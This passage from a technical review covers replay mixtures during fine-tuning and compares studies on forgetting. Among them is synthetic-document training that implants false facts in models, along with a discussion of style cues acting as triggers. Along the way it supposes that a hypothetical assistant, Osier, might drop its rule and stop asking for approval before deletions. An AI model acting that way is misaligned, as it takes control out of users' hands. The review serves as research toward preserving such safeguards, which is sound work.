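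Dropping the tag might not remove the trigger completely. If a model can recognize persona documents by their style, it might associate the persona with that style, as it would with a tag. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model how synthetic their documents looked, it rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. These ratings don't show that models associate the persona with the style, and they changed with training. After training on documents about the more plausible facts, the models rated those documents as more realistic than a sample of real web text. Extra rounds of revision made little difference to the original model's ratings and made Claude 4 Sonnet rate the documents as more synthetic.

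Other researchers have used a trigger on purpose. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), each training document follows a system block, the part of a prompt that holds the developer's standing instructions. The block contains the fact that the document assumes, and is excluded from the loss. The trained model believed facts in its system block more readily than the original model did. But the belief was weaker than in models trained with ordinary SDF on a single fact, and it did not hold up when a user pushed back over several turns. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, because the ordinary models each read 10,000 documents about their fact, while the model with the system block read only 200 to 500 per fact. If Osier's rule depended on a block like this, Osier might drop the rule when a user is impatient, which is when it is most needed.

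### How much a small share can do

Even a 50% replay share gives old text far less weight than it had in pretraining. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a share r of the training data is replayed, keeping the old text is r/(1 − r) times as important as learning the new. That weight is 0.11 for a 10% share and 1 for a 50% share. NVIDIA pretrained its Nemotron model on about 20 trillion tokens. Giving each of those tokens as much importance as each token in a new 5-billion-token collection would require a weight of about 4,000. Any practical share therefore allows some forgetting in exchange for faster learning.

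Small shares nevertheless work surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, about 100,000 invented people through five biographies each. They then trained it on 20,000 new people and tested whether it could still complete facts about the original 100,000, using biographies it hadn't read. Without replay, it completed 5% of these facts exactly. With replay, the results depended much more on whose biographies it saw again than on the share:

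| Replay data | 10% share | 20% share | 33% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography of every original person | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Two biographies of half of the original people | 60% | 59% | 59% |

More than tripling the share made almost no difference, while covering all of the people instead of half added about 18 points. Osier's developer should therefore probably replay a few conversations for every tool and output format rather than many for the most common ones.

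Replay also helped the model retain facts about people who weren't in the replay data. Even if the model completed every fact about the replayed half, it must have completed at least 19% of the facts about the other half to average 60%, compared with 5% without replay. This fits the view that part of the forgetting is a shift in predictions that affects all the old facts, and that replaying any old biography can help correct it.

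These facts are fairly easy to protect because each biography names its subject, which separates the old facts from the new ones. Conversations often lack such a clue, so a 10% replay share may protect behaviour less well.

Developers often can't get the old data and have to generate a substitute with the model. Wang and colleagues tested a method that prompts the original model with passages from the new training text. It selects the passages that receive the most attention from the model, on the theory that they carry the most specific information. The model's continuations become the replay data once near-duplicates are removed. With a 10% share of this data, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed 45% of the old facts, compared with 78% when the replay data was real biographies. Pythia-160M, a smaller model, completed only 7% at a 10% share, 25% at 20% and 30% at 50%. Freezing its first six layers during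 training raised the result at a 10% share to 22%. A share that is large enough with the original data may therefore be much too small with generated data.

Their method also worked on less artificial material. They trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, both models scored about as well as guessing on the non-law MMLU subjects, while with generated replay they scored 40% and 42%. Replay also improved both models' scores on the law questions, so it evidently didn't prevent them from learning the new material.

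Replay can't make up for documents the model learns little from. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Base on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Even after they tuned the replay share and the number of passes over the text, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books fell from 39.5% to 38.2%. They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how they relate to one another, which produced 455 million tokens. Two passes over this collection, with replay from a public web-scale dataset, raised accuracy to 56.2%. The runs don't separate the effect of replay from that of the richer documents, but tuning replay was evidently not enough by itself.

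Thede and colleagues compared fixed shares on larger models and real text. They kept the total number of training tokens the same, so more replay meant less new text. For one comparison, they trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text and replayed part of its own pretraining data. Before this training, its loss on the legal text was 1.492. The last column gives forgetting on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages other than English:

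| Replay share | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Forgetting on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 points |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 points |

The first 10% of replay prevented nearly half of the forgetting on the tests without reducing what the model learned from legal text. Going from 20% to 50% prevented another 1.9 points of forgetting, but the model learned slightly less. The same pattern held for German text and for Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. Across all five comparisons, the smallest replay share tested (10% or 17%) prevented 70% to 93% of the rise in general loss but only 30% to 54% of the forgetting on tests. A developer who checks only the loss on web text will therefore overestimate how well replay is working.

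By some measures, averaging weights can do as well as a small share of replay. When Thede and colleagues averaged the weights of a model trained only on legal text (80%) with those of the original model (20%), the legal loss was 0.970 and forgetting on the tests was 6.4 points, about the same as with 10% replay. But the loss on general text rose by 0.390, much more than with replay. Averaging needs no old data or further training, so a developer could try it before collecting a replay set.

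All of these were base models, and none of the experiments tested whether they could follow an instruction or end a reply. So the finding that 10% or 20% of web text is a good compromise may not apply to an assistant's skills.

### Letting the model's losses set the share

A fixed share replays as much at the start of training, when the model has forgotten nothing, as it does later. It also replays what the model remembers well along with what it is losing. Thede and colleagues try to avoid both kinds of waste by making new and old text compete for places in each batch:

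1. They train a copy of the model on the new text alone until it stops improving. This specialist forgets a lot, but its loss on a new text indicates how well the main model could learn it.
2. They record the specialist's loss on every new text and the original model's loss on every replay text.
3. At each training step, they draw 2,048 sequences, about half of them new and half replay, and measure the current model's loss on each.
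4. They score each sequence by subtracting the recorded loss from the current loss, and train on the 1,024 sequences with the highest scores.

The score measures how much the model still has to learn from a new text, or how much it has forgotten about a replay text. Suppose the model's loss on a column about Osier is 1.9 and the specialist's was 1.5, which gives a score of 0.4. The loss on a Python file has risen from 0.70 to 1.00, for a score of 0.30, and the loss on an encyclopedia article has risen from 2.05 to 2.10, for a score of 0.05. If the batch has room for two texts, the column and the Python file go in.

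At the first step, every replay score is zero, so the model trains only on new text. Replay increases as the model learns the new material and begins to forget the old, and by the end of training, replayed text made up 19% to 32% of the batch. When Nemotron trained on German, the categories of old text it was forgetting fastest appeared up to 2.1 times as often as by chance, while mathematics textbooks, which it retained well, appeared less often.

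The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Thede and colleagues emphasize that on legal text their method reduced the rise in Nemotron's general loss by 43%, but this compares an average replay share of 21% with a fixed share of 10%. Compared with a fixed 20%, their method reduced the rise from 0.082 to 0.071 and forgetting on the tests from 5.5 to 4.9 points. They ran each condition only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The German run is better evidence, because with an average share of 24%, Nemotron forgot about as little as it did with a fixed 32% and learned the German text better than with any fixed share.

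With Qwen3.5, the adaptive method did slightly worse than fixed replay. The 9-billion-parameter model forgot 6.1 points on German with an average replay share of 16%, compared with 5.2 points with a fixed 17%. Qwen's pretraining data aren't public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's instead. They think this made the scores less reliable. Qwen hadn't learned that data as thoroughly as Nemotron had, so it could lower its replay scores partly by learning the data instead of recovering its own old skills. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics. They suggest scoring replay by KL divergence from the original model, which would avoid the problem, but they haven't tested it.

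The method can protect only what its pool of old data represents. If Osier's pool contained only web text, the scores wouldn't show that Osier was forgetting how to format tool calls. The developer would have to add saved conversations and measure loss only on the replies, so that a long user prompt didn't hide damage to a short reply. Using the method on a finished assistant would also be new.

This method takes more compute than fixed replay, because it requires training the specialist and scoring twice as many sequences as the model trains on. A smaller model can do much of this extra computation. When the team recorded the batches chosen for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and trained a 35-billion-parameter one on them, the larger model forgot 5.0 points, compared with 9.1 without replay and 4.4 with a fixed 32% replay.

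Shihab and colleagues also use a small model to plan replay for a larger one, but for a series of chat tasks. A small neural network, the controller, looks at validation losses on the current task and all earlier ones every 50 steps, including whether each loss is rising or falling. It then decides how much of the next training should come from each task. The controller learns by reinforcement learning while a 410-million-parameter model trains on the tasks, and its reward is

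$$R = -\Delta \ell_{current} - \lambda\,\overline{\max(0, \Delta \ell_{old})} + \beta S$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the change in a validation loss, the bar is an average over the earlier tasks, and S is a safety score. The weights λ and β set how much retention and safety matter. The controller earns reward when the model learns the current task without getting worse at the earlier ones. The team then freezes the controller and uses it to train the larger model. This assumes that small and large models forget the same tasks. Rankings of which tasks were most vulnerable to forgetting did agree closely between the two, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.90, though agreement was weaker for medicine and law.

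Averaged over five sequences of tasks, Llama 3 8B gave these results. The safety score rewards refusing harmful requests and penalizes refusing harmless ones:

| Replay method | Forgetting | Accuracy on each task just after learning it | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 points | 72.4% | 54.7 |
| Fixed 10% | 20.0 points | 69.8% | 70.2 |
| Fixed 30% | 15.9 points | 67.0% | 75.4 |
| In proportion to rising losses | 12.8 points | 68.7% | 79.4 |
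| Learned controller | 8.6 points | 70.4% | 85.8 |

The simple rule in the fourth row, which replays a task more when its validation loss is rising, achieved a good part of the improvement without reinforcement learning. A developer with limited resources could start with this rule. The learned controller did better partly because it acted sooner. In the sequence that began with safety conversations, it increased safety replay during the creative-writing stage before the safety loss peaked.

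The controller also needs an explicit measure of whatever it should preserve. When Shihab and colleagues removed the safety term from the reward, the safety score fell from 85.8 to 78.4, while forgetting hardly changed. A controller for Osier would need a validation set of risky deletion requests, because losses on general chat could stay low while Osier stopped asking for approval. It would also need access to the earlier data for replay. The experiment used only conversations, so it doesn't show whether the controller could balance persona documents against chat.

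### Reported mixtures

In the table below, "compared" means that the researchers tried several replay shares, and "adopted" means that they seem to have chosen one without comparing others. The two studies closest to character training, which teach beliefs or motives through documents, both adopted equal parts of documents and general text. The researchers who compared shares were mostly teaching facts, domains or ordinary tasks. Their results are a reasonable starting point for Osier, but they can't replace testing several shares on Osier and measuring both its rule and its chat skills.

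| Study and starting model | New data | Replay data | Replay share | Result | Choice of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Documents that assume a false fact | Web text | 50% | Intended to keep the fact out of unrelated answers | Adopted |
| Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air base model | Charter documents | General text | 50% | Charter followed in 90% of cases after ambiguous demonstrations | Adopted |
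| Shi and colleagues, three small assistants | Short answers about new facts | The assistant's own chat answers | 50% of sequences, 20% of loss weight | Forgetting of 2.4 points, against 28.1 without replay | Same in all six settings |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B assistant | Company documents | The assistant's own chat answers | 30% | IFEval of 79%, against 45% without replay and 85% originally | Compared |
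| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Biographies of 20,000 new people | One biography of each original person | 10% | 78% of old facts kept, against 5% without replay | Compared |
| Thede and colleagues, Nemotron 12B base model | Legal text | Its own pretraining data | 20% | Forgetting of 5.5 points, against 12.2 without replay | Compared |
| Thede and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B base model | German text | Nemotron's pretraining data | 17% | Forgetting of 5.2 points, against 10.8 without replay | Compared |
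| Shihab and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | A series of chat tasks | Conversations from earlier tasks | 30% | Forgetting of 15.9 points, against 32.6 without replay | Compared |
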